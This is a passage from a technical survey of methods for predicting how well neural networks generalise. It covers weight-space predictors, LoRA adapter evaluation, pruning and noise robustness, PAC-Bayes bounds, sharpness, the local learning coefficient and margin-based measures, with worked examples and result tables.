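| New shapes of familiar size | 0.795 | 0.577 | 0.849 |
| Shapes larger than any used for fitting | 0.445 | 0.079 | 0.207 |
| Vision transformers from an unfamiliar pretrained network | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.203 |

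In the first three rows, the test networks come from the same dataset and the same range of recipes as the networks used for fitting. The hierarchical model does well in all three rows, and its advantage is greatest when few networks are available. With the full ResNet collection, it only matches the flat graph.

In one ablation, a test that removes part of a model, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues dropped the updates among individual neurons and pooled each layer straight away. Surprisingly, τ on the full ResNet collection was 0.898, as good as before. A model that pools this way gives the same output however the connections within a layer are rearranged, so, like the 56 statistics, it cannot distinguish a shuffled network from the original. The improvement over layer statistics seems to come from relating the summaries of different layers to one another, and the exact wiring between neurons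 adds nothing measurable on this collection.

The tests rank networks by accuracy and do not include training accuracy for comparison, so the question raised by Unterthiner's ResNets remains open for these collections too. The five checkpoints per run may also make the task easier, because accuracy usually changes during training and a predictor could gain some rank agreement just by telling early checkpoints from late ones.

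#### New shapes, larger networks and new starting points

The strong result in the fourth row of the table may overstate transfer to new architectures, because the test networks have new shapes but share their starting weights with the networks used for fitting. The researchers cut all the networks in this collection out of the same eight large pretrained networks, keeping the biggest weights, and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100.

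The fifth row gives results for predictors fitted on networks with at most 48 million parameters and tested on networks with 60 to 86 million. The larger networks are also more accurate, with a mean of 83% compared with 55%, so the predictors have to extrapolate in both size and accuracy. The hierarchical model consistently underestimates the accuracy of the largest networks, and its R² of 0.046 is hardly better than guessing the mean. Layer statistics rank the large networks better, with a τ of 0.445, but their estimates are so spread out that R² is −1.112.

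The last row is the strongest evidence against these predictors. For this test, the researchers left out every network fine-tuned from one of the five pretrained networks, fitted the predictors on the other four groups, and tested them on the missing group. Only the starting weights were new, since the dataset, architecture and fine-tuning recipe also appeared in the groups used for fitting. The best τ was 0.203, and every R² was negative.

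Results within the four familiar groups suggest why. Layer statistics had a τ of 0.855 over all the test networks from these groups, but averaged only 0.600 within groups, and had a τ of −0.092 in one of them. Much of the overall score came from differences between the groups, since some pretrained networks lead to better results than others. Depth, a hyperparameter, caused the same problem in the tests of norms, and here the choice of pretrained network causes it. The hierarchical model relied less on differences between groups, with an average τ of 0.802 within them, but it also failed on the new group.

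Most published networks of this type are fine-tuned from a few widely shared pretrained networks, so the collection used to train a predictor for them could include every common starting point. The collection would need new examples whenever another pretrained network became popular.

### One predictor for many architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein handle differences in architecture through the way they represent a network. If one layer's neurons are reordered, the columns of the next weight matrix must be reordered to match, and a connection that skips over layers can tie many matrices together in this way. They call each shared set of positions an interface, and their program finds the interfaces automatically from the network's code. A Transformer with 85 million parameters has 301 interfaces, compared with about 84,000 neurons, so relating every interface to every other one takes a manageable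 amount of computation. The same predictor can also take networks of different shapes as input.

The main test used 1,200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, in 100 shapes with 0.11 to 9.1 million parameters. Each shape had 12 networks, one for each combination of four training-set sizes and three learning rates. The predictor estimated each network's loss on 20 groups of classes, for clean, blurred and noisy images. The split between training and test networks kept all 12 networks of a shape together, so the predictor was tested only on shapes it had not seen in training.

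After fitting on 43 shapes with at most 2.12 million parameters, the predictor ranked the networks within seven new shapes with an average τ of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best competing method. On eight larger shapes, with about 2.8 to 9.1 million parameters, the predictor scored 0.75 and the best competing method 0.58. The predictor's estimates worsened more than its ranking did, with the squared error more than doubling.

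Kozyra and Bronstein's τ of 0.75 is not directly comparable with the 0.207 that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues found for larger networks, because the tasks differ. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues rank all the large networks together, so their predictor must also capture which shapes are better. Kozyra and Bronstein avoid this difficulty by ranking only networks of the same shape.

Their test also uses the same 12 recipes for every shape. More training data usually lowers the loss, so a predictor could do well by inferring the amount of data and the learning rate from the weights, then ranking the recipes in their usual order. Each shape has only one network per recipe, so the ranking cannot show whether the predictor distinguishes networks trained in the same way. A regression on the two recipe settings would show how much they explain. The test does show that whatever the predictor uses carries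 over to larger networks of the same family. Transfer to other datasets and model families remains untested, as the paper notes.

### Fine-tuning updates to language models

Large language models have too many weights for most of these methods, but a common way of adapting them changes far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds an update made from two thin matrices:

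W_new = W + BA

If W is 3,000 × 3,000, it has 9 million entries. The update needs only 48,000 if B is 3,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 3,000. People share these updates, called adapters, as small files, often without saying how well the adapters perform.

Adapters have a symmetry of their own. Doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged, and more generally, for any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A gives the same update. Here r is the shared dimension, 8 in the example. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before fitting anything:

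1. Factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular unit vectors and each R is a small r × r matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ. Its singular values are also those of the full update BA.
3. Multiply the resulting directions by Q_B and Q_A. The update is now a sum of r parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength.
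4. Put the parts in a fixed order, fix their signs, and feed them to a Transformer that predicts accuracy.

All equivalent pairs B and A give the same input in step 4, except in the rare case that two singular values are equal. GLNet, an earlier method, instead leaves the ambiguity in the data and uses a predictor whose output is the same for every equivalent pair.

The researchers used varied hyperparameters to train adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on the ARC-Easy science questions. They fitted the predictors on 80% of the adapters and tested them on 10%.

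| Method | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network on raw B and A | 0.716 | 0.719 | 1.29 |
| GLNet | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.43 |
| W2T | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.32 |

Both methods that deal with the symmetry rank adapters far better than the simple network does, so dealing with it clearly matters. The choice between those two methods affects the ranking less. W2T's advantage is larger in the Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves rather than their ranks.

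These results are impressive, although the adapters probably include a few obvious failures. For the simple network, the root-mean-square error is 3.31 points, more than twice the mean error, so a minority of adapters must account for most of the squared error. Detecting adapters whose training went badly would raise the Pearson correlation considerably. The high Spearman correlation shows that W2T also ranks the remaining adapters well.

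The test adapters share their base model, task and range of recipes with those used for fitting. Han and colleagues found that a predictor fitted to ARC-Easy accuracy also helped to find adapters trained for four other tasks, although on one of them, a set of mathematics problems, it did worse than comparing the raw weights directly. Another version, fitted to identify attributes of the training images, worked almost as well on adapters for the next release of the same image generator. Neither experiment shows whether accuracy predictions hold for a new task or base model.

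### Recognising the dataset from the weights

In *WeightCLIP*, Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026) train one encoder for weights and another for small samples of images, so that a network and the dataset it was trained on receive similar codes. They do not predict accuracy. They built one collection of 10,000 checkpoints from small convolutional networks trained on 20 datasets, and another of 1,000 ResNet checkpoints from 10 datasets. Each collection has a single architecture. The weight encoder is trained on altered copies of the weights instead of having permutation symmetry built in.

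Codes learned from the weights alone were enough to identify a small network's training dataset 77% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Adding a step that matched weights to datasets raised the accuracy to 98%. In the ResNets, the information that identified the dataset was spread through the whole network, not just in the output layer.

If a collection includes networks trained on several datasets, a learned predictor can predict high accuracy for a network just by recognising that it was trained on an easy dataset, without any information about how well that particular network learned. This is useful for datasets in the collection, but relying on it is risky because it doesn't work for datasets missing from the collection.

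Asefaw and colleagues also used a few images from each of six datasets that they had left out to retrieve the ResNet with the closest code. Without further training, the retrieved networks had an average accuracy of 26.3%, little better than the 23.5% or so expected from guessing. After one pass through the new training data, the average rose to 55.6%, compared with 43.2% for networks chosen by an earlier retrieval method. Matching the codes therefore helped to find a good starting point for training.

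## Training loss after weights are removed or disturbed

One way to predict how well a trained network generalises is to change its weights and measure how much its loss on the training examples rises. The researcher can prune the network, which sets some weights to zero, or add random noise to every weight. Neither method requires retraining. If the loss stays low after large changes, the network should have a small generalisation gap.

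### Searching for the limit

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, define prunability as the smallest fraction of weights a network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. They find this fraction with a simple search.

1. Record the training loss L of the intact network.
2. Set the smallest 98% of the weights, by absolute value, to zero.
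3. Rerun the training examples. If the loss is at most 1.1 L, stop.
4. Otherwise return to the intact network, remove a slightly smaller share, and repeat step 3.

The search has 50 candidate shares, and the prunability is the fraction of weights left when it stops. The name is a little confusing, because a low prunability means that most of the weights can be removed.

Their noise measure uses the same 10% tolerance. Each weight wᵢ receives random noise with variance σ²|wᵢ|, so larger weights get more noise. A search finds the largest σ² that keeps the average loss within the tolerance. The measure is 1/σ², so it is high for networks that tolerate little noise.

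Suppose a linear model has four weights, its inputs are uncorrelated and each have a mean square of 1, and training has reached the lowest possible squared loss, 1.00. Changing a weight by u then adds exactly u² to the loss. The limit on the loss is 1.10.

Suppose the weights are 3, 1, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing the smallest three raises the loss to 2.05, which is too high. Removing the smallest two raises it to 1.05, which is acceptable, so the prunability is 2/4 = 0.5. Noise adds σ²(3 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 4.3σ² to the loss on average. The loss is 1.17 at σ² = 0.04 and 1.09 at σ² = 0.02, and narrowing the interval between these values gives σ² of about 0.023.

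| Weights | Prunability | Largest σ² | 1/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 43 |
| 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.029 | 35 |

The second model tolerates more noise than the first because its weights are smaller in total, but it cannot lose even one weight. The two measures give different results because prunability, unlike the noise measure, depends on how many weights are close to zero.

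### The PAC-Bayes argument

The randomly chosen predictor in a PAC-Bayes bound is here the trained network after random damage. The theory compares two probability distributions over weights. The prior P has to be fixed before anyone sees the training data, while the posterior Q can depend on them. McAllester's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

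average true error − average training error ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how much Q differs from P. When it is large, the weights may depend heavily on the particular training sample, so the theorem allows a larger gap.

For pruning, Kuhn and colleagues use a result that McAllester derived for dropout. A network drawn from Q is the trained network with each weight removed with probability α and standard normal noise added to the rest. A network drawn from P has the same pattern of removals, but its surviving weights are pure noise around zero. Removed weights are zero under both distributions and add nothing to the divergence, while each survivor adds wᵢ²/2. On average a share 1 − α survives, so

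average gap ≤ √(((1 − α)/2 · ‖w‖² + ln(m/δ) + ln c) / (2(m − 1)))

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is the number of values of α that the search may try. The ln c term is there because the search picks the best α after seeing the data. A network that can lose more weights within the tolerance has a larger α and a lower bound. If the noise has standard deviation σ instead of 1, and no weights are removed, the divergence becomes ‖w‖²/(2σ²), so a network that tolerates more noise also has a lower bound.

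The resulting bounds are usually useless as guarantees. Suppose a network has a million weights of typical size 0.05, so that ‖w‖² is 2,500. Noise with standard deviation 1 would be 20 times as large as a typical weight, and the bound would apply to a network that no longer works. Noise with standard deviation 0.005 might be harmless, but it raises ‖w‖²/2σ² to 50 million. With 50,000 training examples, the bound then permits a gap in error rates of about 22, although the gap can't exceed 1.

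Kuhn and colleagues accept that their bound is vacuous for many large networks, and Jiang and colleagues say the same of almost all existing bounds. They cite Dziugaite and Roy as an exception, who obtained bounds below 1 by optimising the noise distribution. Zhang and Louis report a concern that such optimised bounds are tighter but give less insight into why networks generalise.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to prunability. It averages over many networks damaged by random weight removal and noise, whereas prunability removes the smallest weights, adds no noise and leaves out ‖w‖². The bound is a reason to try prunability, but only experiments can show whether it works.

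### The results on 324 networks

Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They combined three widths, three depths, three dropout rates and three strengths of weight decay, with and without data augmentation, and trained each combination from two random starting points. The table compares the measures with the generalisation gap. Adjusted R² is the R² of a straight-line fit, corrected slightly for the number of inputs.

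| Measure | τ | Adjusted R² | Conditional mutual information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.032 |
| Prunability with random removal | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.038 |
| Noise measure | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Summed training losses (negative) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.019 |
| Margin regression | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.176 |
| Frobenius norm | −0.61 | 0.78 | 0.061 |
| Final training loss | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.000 |

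Prunability ranks about 82% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 71% for the noise measure. The final training loss is almost unrelated to the generalisation gap, so prunability is not just a proxy for how closely the networks fitted their data.

Two measures rank the networks better, but each needs more information. The first sums the training loss after every epoch, so it requires a log of the training run. The second is a regression on the distances of training examples from the network's decision boundaries, and fitting its coefficients requires networks whose generalisation gaps are already known.

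The overall figure for prunability hides large differences between hyperparameters. The next table gives ψ for each setting.

| Setting varied | Prunability | Noise measure | Summed training losses (negative) | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.81 | −0.80 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.07 |
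| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| Average (Ψ) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.11 |

Prunability orders 85% of pairs of networks correctly when only dropout differs, 58% when only width differs, and about half when only weight decay or data augmentation differs. It scores 0.22 higher than the noise measure in overall τ, but only 0.02 higher in Ψ. Without the dropout row, the noise measure averages slightly higher, at 0.12 against 0.10.

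Much of prunability's success therefore seems to come from detecting dropout. This is unsurprising, since dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, and pruning tests that ability. The search grid may explain some of the weak scores elsewhere. It allows only 50 values, so similar networks often tie, and ties pull τ towards zero.

#### Width

Kuhn and colleagues proposed prunability partly to fix a problem with earlier measures based on compression. In a small demonstration on ResNets, wider networks generalised better and kept more weights after pruning, but a smaller fraction of them. The large collection gives some support for using the fraction, since the number of weights left after pruning has an overall τ of only 0.04 and mostly ranks networks of different depths and widths in the wrong order.

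But the fraction of weights that can be removed without harm may not depend much on width either. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) pruned fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, the widest 50 times as wide as the narrowest. The fraction was largely the same at every size. A quantity that hardly changes with width cannot explain much of the advantage of wide networks, which is consistent with the ψ of 0.16.

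#### A strong correlation with the wrong sign

The Frobenius norm in these tables is the number of layers times the geometric mean of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. It explains more of the variation in the gap than any other single measure in the study, with an adjusted R² of 0.78. But networks with larger norms tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what norm theory predicts. Choosing the network with the smaller norm would have been wrong in about 80% of pairs.

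R² does not reveal this failure, because the regression chooses the slope, including its sign, after seeing the gaps. Earlier experiments would have suggested the wrong sign, since the same formula had a τ of +0.42 on the networks that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2019. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to dropout, which lowers the gap while the norm grows. The norm is informative here only if similar networks with known gaps are available to show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

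### Double descent

As a network gets wider, its test loss sometimes falls, rises, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is hard for complexity measures to track because many of them change steadily with size. Kuhn and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 32 widths on CIFAR-100 and compared each measure with test loss and test error, the share of wrong answers. Effective dimensionality, in the third row, counts the directions in which changing the weights raises the training loss steeply.

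| Measure | τ with test loss | τ with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Noise measure | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Effective dimensionality | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.10 | −0.54 |
| Margin regression | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Summed training losses (negative) | −0.29 | −0.94 |

Prunability correlates with test loss more strongly than the other measures do. Its correlation with test error is much weaker, only about two standard errors from zero (the standard error is 0.06). Unlike test error, test loss also depends on the network's confidence, so a network that becomes more certain of its wrong answers has a higher loss but makes no more errors. Someone choosing a network for its accuracy would do better with the margin regression.

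The correlation for the summed training losses changed sign between the experiments. Among the 324 networks, a larger sum went with a smaller generalisation gap, but in this experiment it correlated almost perfectly with more test errors. In a further experiment with ResNet-18, prunability correlated strongly with both test loss and test error, although the margin method did better.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether pruning is just a form of noise. They compared pruning some of a network's weights with changing the same weights by random amounts of the same total size. Pruning generally raised the training loss more than noise did. In ResNet-18, pruning sometimes lowered the test loss, which noise never did, but this did not happen in a smaller convolutional network. They suspect that the improvement in test loss explains why prunability predicts generalisation better, though a result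 from one of two architectures is weak evidence for this.

### Sharpness

The noise search fixes the rise in loss and looks for the size of the disturbance. Sharpness usually works the other way round, by fixing the size ρ of the disturbance u and measuring the rise in training loss L:

average-case sharpness = mean of L(w + u) − L(w), for random u of typical size ρ

worst-case sharpness = maximum of L(w + u) − L(w), for all u of size at most ρ

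Near a minimum of the loss, the average increase in loss when the weights are disturbed slightly depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and the worst-case increase depends on the largest curvature. One informal argument that flat minima generalise better is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, and a network in a flat region still has a low loss after the shift.

Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change its raw sharpness without changing its outputs. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of such symmetries, there is always an equally good minimum that is as sharp as one likes. In the earlier example, the weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both give 6x for positive x. Adding 0.1 to the second weight changes the output to 6.2x for the first pair and 8x for the second.

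The usual fix is to scale the disturbance to the size of each weight. A 10% increase in the second weight then gives 6.6x in both cases. This version of sharpness is called adaptive sharpness, and rescaling does not affect it. Kuhn and colleagues' noise measure only partly removes the effect of rescaling, because it makes the variance of the noise, rather than its standard deviation, proportional to the size of the weight.

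Jiang and colleagues add that noise of one fixed size can flip the signs of many small weights, which is another reason for scaling. The best measure in their 2019 study was scaled worst-case sharpness, based on the smallest disturbance that raises training error to 10%. The table compares it with three alternatives, using averages over five repetitions of the CIFAR-10 experiment.

| Disturbance | Same size for every weight | Scaled to each weight |
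|---|---|---|
| Random noise | τ 0.30, Ψ 0.35 | τ 0.36, Ψ 0.32 |
| Worst direction | τ 0.40, Ψ 0.40 | τ 0.48, Ψ 0.51 |

Scaling clearly helps in the worst case. For random noise, it raises the overall τ but lowers Ψ.

These scores are for the tolerated disturbance alone. When Jiang and colleagues put the scaled worst-case disturbance back into the full PAC-Bayes bound, τ fell from 0.48 to −0.16. Among networks of different depths or widths, the bound scored almost exactly the same as a parameter count. In this collection, sharpness therefore predicted the gap, but the full bound that motivates it did not. Zhang and Louis add that several PAC-Bayes measures of this kind hardly change when wrong labels replace some training labels, although test error rises.

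### Vision and language transformers

The early successes of sharpness came from small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, which should make generalisation easier to predict. Enlarging a classifier's outputs can lower both its loss and its sharpness, so they also measured sharpness with the outputs rescaled to a standard size.

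Their first collection contains 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With rescaled outputs, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a similar method from the others, but this division did not correspond to differences in test error. Without rescaling, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

The other two collections consist of fine-tuned networks. Among 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, sharpness did not identify the most accurate on ImageNet, but sharper networks did consistently better on sketches and other unusual images. The researchers also tested 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed. Error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of deliberately tricky sentences, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

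These networks differ from the earlier ones in architecture, amount of data and how closely they fit it. To separate the effects of these differences, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was weak, and its sign depended on the version of sharpness (0.30 or −0.36). For the transformers, the correlation was no better among those with the same augmentation, and without output rescaling it was −0.68. Fitting the training data closely is therefore not enough to restore the link between sharpness and test error.

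#### The learning rate as a common cause

In both architectures, networks trained with a higher learning rate were flatter. A high learning rate often helps a network that starts from random weights, so flatness and accuracy rise together. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate can destroy useful features from pretraining and lower accuracy on unusual images, while still making the network flatter. This would explain why the correlation between flatness and accuracy changes sign between collections.

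The same objection may apply to pruning. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that high learning rates produce networks that are easier to prune and rely less on misleading cues in the training data. The paper defines prunability differently, as the share of test accuracy that remains after pruning. Even so, the learning rate can evidently raise both a network's tolerance for pruning and its accuracy, without either causing the other.

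#### No single sharpness for all data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. It multiplies each input by a coefficient βᵢ, which is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness near a minimum is Σ|βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. A model with coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) has an average-case sharpness of 3 and a worst-case sharpness of 3, while one with coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1) has 4 and 1. The first model is therefore flatter than the second on average but sharper in the worst case.

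Whether the sum or the maximum better predicts generalisation depends on the data. The sum is better if only a few inputs matter, and the maximum is better if all matter about equally. The researchers trained 200 such models on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, and even the appropriate measure reached a τ of only about 0.8. For real images or text, nobody knows which kind of sharpness suits the data, so a user cannot choose the right one in advance.

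### Symmetries in attention

Adaptive sharpness may also fail on transformers because it corrects for too few symmetries. An attention layer compares words or image patches using the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of two weight matrices. Inserting any invertible matrix G and its inverse between the two matrices leaves this product unchanged, as with the two factors of a LoRA update. Adaptive sharpness correctly handles the case that Andriushchenko and colleagues considered, in which G multiplies everything by one number.

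Rotating the weights can change which entries the noise disturbs, even when the network still computes the same function. Suppose that one row of W_Q is (1, 0). Noise scaled to each weight disturbs only the first entry. After a 45-degree rotation, the row is about (0.71, 0.71), and the noise disturbs both entries.

In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) treat all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point in a curved space, and measure disturbances along the shortest paths between such points. Adaptive sharpness is a first approximation to their measure. They report that the higher-order terms are crucial, and that the full measure correlates with generalisation more strongly than any earlier one they know of, on vision and language transformers.

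This is good evidence that the earlier failure came partly from measuring the disturbance badly. The learning rate remains a problem, because it changes both the function a network computes and the way its weights express that function. The Frobenius norm example is also a reason to check that a strong correlation has the same sign in every collection.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) also defines flatness after removing symmetries, and proves theorems connecting it to generalisation. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses entropy to measure how evenly the loss curvature is spread over directions, and reports a strong correlation with generalisation. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines ordinary sharpness with the norm of the weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds do. Simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other, so the combination is harder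 to manipulate than sharpness alone.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. It measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights around a trained network shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor.

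With a single weight w and a loss of w², the good region is the interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. A steeper loss of 100w² gives an interval a tenth as long, but the exponent is still 1/2. For a loss of w⁴ the exponent is 1/4, and a weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Unlike sharpness, λ does not depend on how steep an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum is. It is closer to a count of the directions that affect the loss, where each direction adds 1/2, or less if the loss is unusually flat along it.

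*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the trained weights. Such changes include the rescaling of ReLU units and the symmetries of attention.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives an estimator for transformers that turns the definition back into a disturbance of the weights:

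estimated λ = nβ × (mean training loss at sampled weights − training loss at the trained weights)

Here n is the number of training examples. The sampling starts at the trained weights and takes many small random steps. The setting β controls how strongly it favours weights with a low training loss, and γ controls how strongly it is pulled back towards the start. Gaussian noise disturbs the weights in every direction, however steeply the loss rises, whereas this procedure moves them mostly in directions that raise the loss only slightly.

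Unlike the definition, the estimate depends on β, γ and the quality of the sampling. Rescaling the weights can also change the result, because the pull towards the start uses ordinary distance. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests sampling methods on networks for which a theorem gives the exact λ, a check that is not available for an ordinary language model.

In theory, λ is linked to generalisation because a Bayesian learner's expected excess test loss is about λ/n when n is large. But this result applies to predictions averaged over many settings of the weights, whereas standard training produces a single setting. It therefore does not guarantee that the network with the smaller λ, out of two trained networks, has the higher held-out accuracy.

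## Margins, internal representations and synthetic test sets

A researcher can also leave the weights as they are and study how the network treats its training examples. Two networks may both label every training image correctly, but one may come much closer to getting some wrong. Other predictors test the network on artificial images made from the training set. The most successful of these uses an image generator to produce a substitute test set. Researchers disagree about whether such a method explains generalisation or only measures it.

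### Margins at hidden layers

The margin of an example is the distance it would have to move before the network changed its answer. The boundary between two classes in a deep network is too irregular for anyone to compute this distance exactly. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, approximate it by treating the network as linear near each example. If f_i is the score of the correct class and f_j is the highest other score, then

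d(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

The numerator is the lead of the correct class, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink as x moves. If the lead is 15 and the difference between the gradients is (3, 4), which has length 5, the boundary is about 15/5 = 3 units away.

The formula also works at a hidden layer, where x is the list of that layer's outputs for the example. But rescaling a ReLU network's layers changes these distances without changing any predictions. To cancel this effect, Jiang and colleagues compute the variance of each of the layer's outputs over the training examples, add the variances, and divide every distance by the square root of the total.

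They turn the distances into a prediction in three steps.

1. Compute the normalised margins of all correctly labelled training examples at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.
2. Summarise each layer by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and an upper and a lower limit for typical values. This gives 20 numbers per network.
3. Take logarithms and fit a linear regression to the generalisation gaps of networks whose gaps are known.

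Because the third step needs a collection of models, this method is partly a learned predictor. The table gives R² for networks left out of the regression, on collections of 216, 216 and 324 networks.

| Version | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Without normalisation | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
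| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |

Using several layers matters a lot in the middle column and little in the others. The scores are also higher where the gaps vary more, since a wide spread makes a high R² easier to reach. The gaps run from 1 to 75 points in the last collection but only from 6 to 13.5 in the middle one. Repeated runs with identical settings may also have raised the scores, if such runs ended up on both sides of the split.

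### Where margins fail

Mouton repeated the regression on the tasks of the 2020 contest, using hidden layers only. R² was above 0.93 on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, but below 0.25 on Tasks 5, 7, 8 and 9. Some of these failures came from overfitting. With the input layer included, the regression for Task 9 had 20 inputs but was fitted to only 21 networks, and its R² was about −2,215. Keeping two summary numbers per layer instead of five raised R² to 0.80. On Tasks 7 and 8, R² stayed below 0.4 in every version, perhaps because their networks differ little in accuracy.

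Someone without a model collection can instead rank networks by their average margin, but must choose a layer at which to measure it. Averaged over the eight tasks, Kendall's τ between average margin and test accuracy was 0.51 for the first hidden layer and 0.35 for the last, but the better layer varied by task. The last layer did better on Task 1 (0.83 against 0.58) and the first did better on Task 4 (0.80 against 0.11). *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) also found that the layer matters in networks that detect doctored photographs. Margins at the first and last layers correlated clearly with the generalisation gap, while those in between did not.

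Mouton could not trace the failures to any one hyperparameter. When only weight decay varied, first-layer margins ranked the networks perfectly on Tasks 6 and 9 but did no better than chance on Task 8. When only depth varied, ψ was 0.96 on Task 1 and −0.50 on Task 8.

Noise in the training data can also make margins misleading. In Mouton's experiments on small networks, wrong labels shrank the margins even of correctly labelled examples, and generalisation did get worse. Images with added random noise also had small margins, but they did not make generalisation worse. Average margins can therefore be compared fairly only between networks that have learned similar mixtures of clean and noisy examples.

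### Measuring in the directions that matter

Margins measured on the input images predict generalisation poorly, with an average τ of 0.24 and negative values on two tasks. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) argue in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the nearest decision boundary often lies in an irrelevant direction. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image. Brightening them might change a network's prediction, but no test image has bright border pixels.

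They therefore measure distance only along the principal components of the training images, the directions in which the images vary most. If the rows of P are the chosen directions, the formula becomes

d(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖P(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖

In the example with a gradient difference of (3, 4), if only the first direction counts, the length falls from 5 to 3 and the margin rises from 3 to 5. For greater accuracy, they apply the formula repeatedly, taking a small step towards the boundary each time.

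Three to eight directions were enough, although a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers. The average τ rose to 0.66, and these constrained margins beat first-layer margins on six of the eight tasks. On the two tasks where the researchers kept adding directions, the advantage gradually disappeared, which supports their explanation. Depth remains a problem on Task 1, where the relationship between margin and accuracy is different for networks with two convolutional layers than for networks with six. On Task 5, τ was only 0.23, and no single hyperparameter seemed to be responsible.

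*Neural Expansion* (2026) also measures margins in a chosen direction. It proves that, when the network is nearly linear around an example, a larger lead for the correct class guarantees a larger margin in that direction.

### Clusters and mixtures

The winning entry in the 2020 contest multiplies two quantities. Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, reasoned that a network should generalise well if its hidden layers represent images of the same class similarly. They measure this with the Davies–Bouldin index, an established score for the quality of clusters:

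DB = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (S_i + S_j) / M_ij

K is the number of classes, S_i is the scatter of class i around its centre, and M_ij is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. For two classes that each have a scatter of 1, the index is 0.2 if their centres are 10 apart and 0.5 if they are 4 apart. A high index means loose, overlapping clusters. Natekar and Sharma found that averaging over the other classes usually worked better than taking the maximum.

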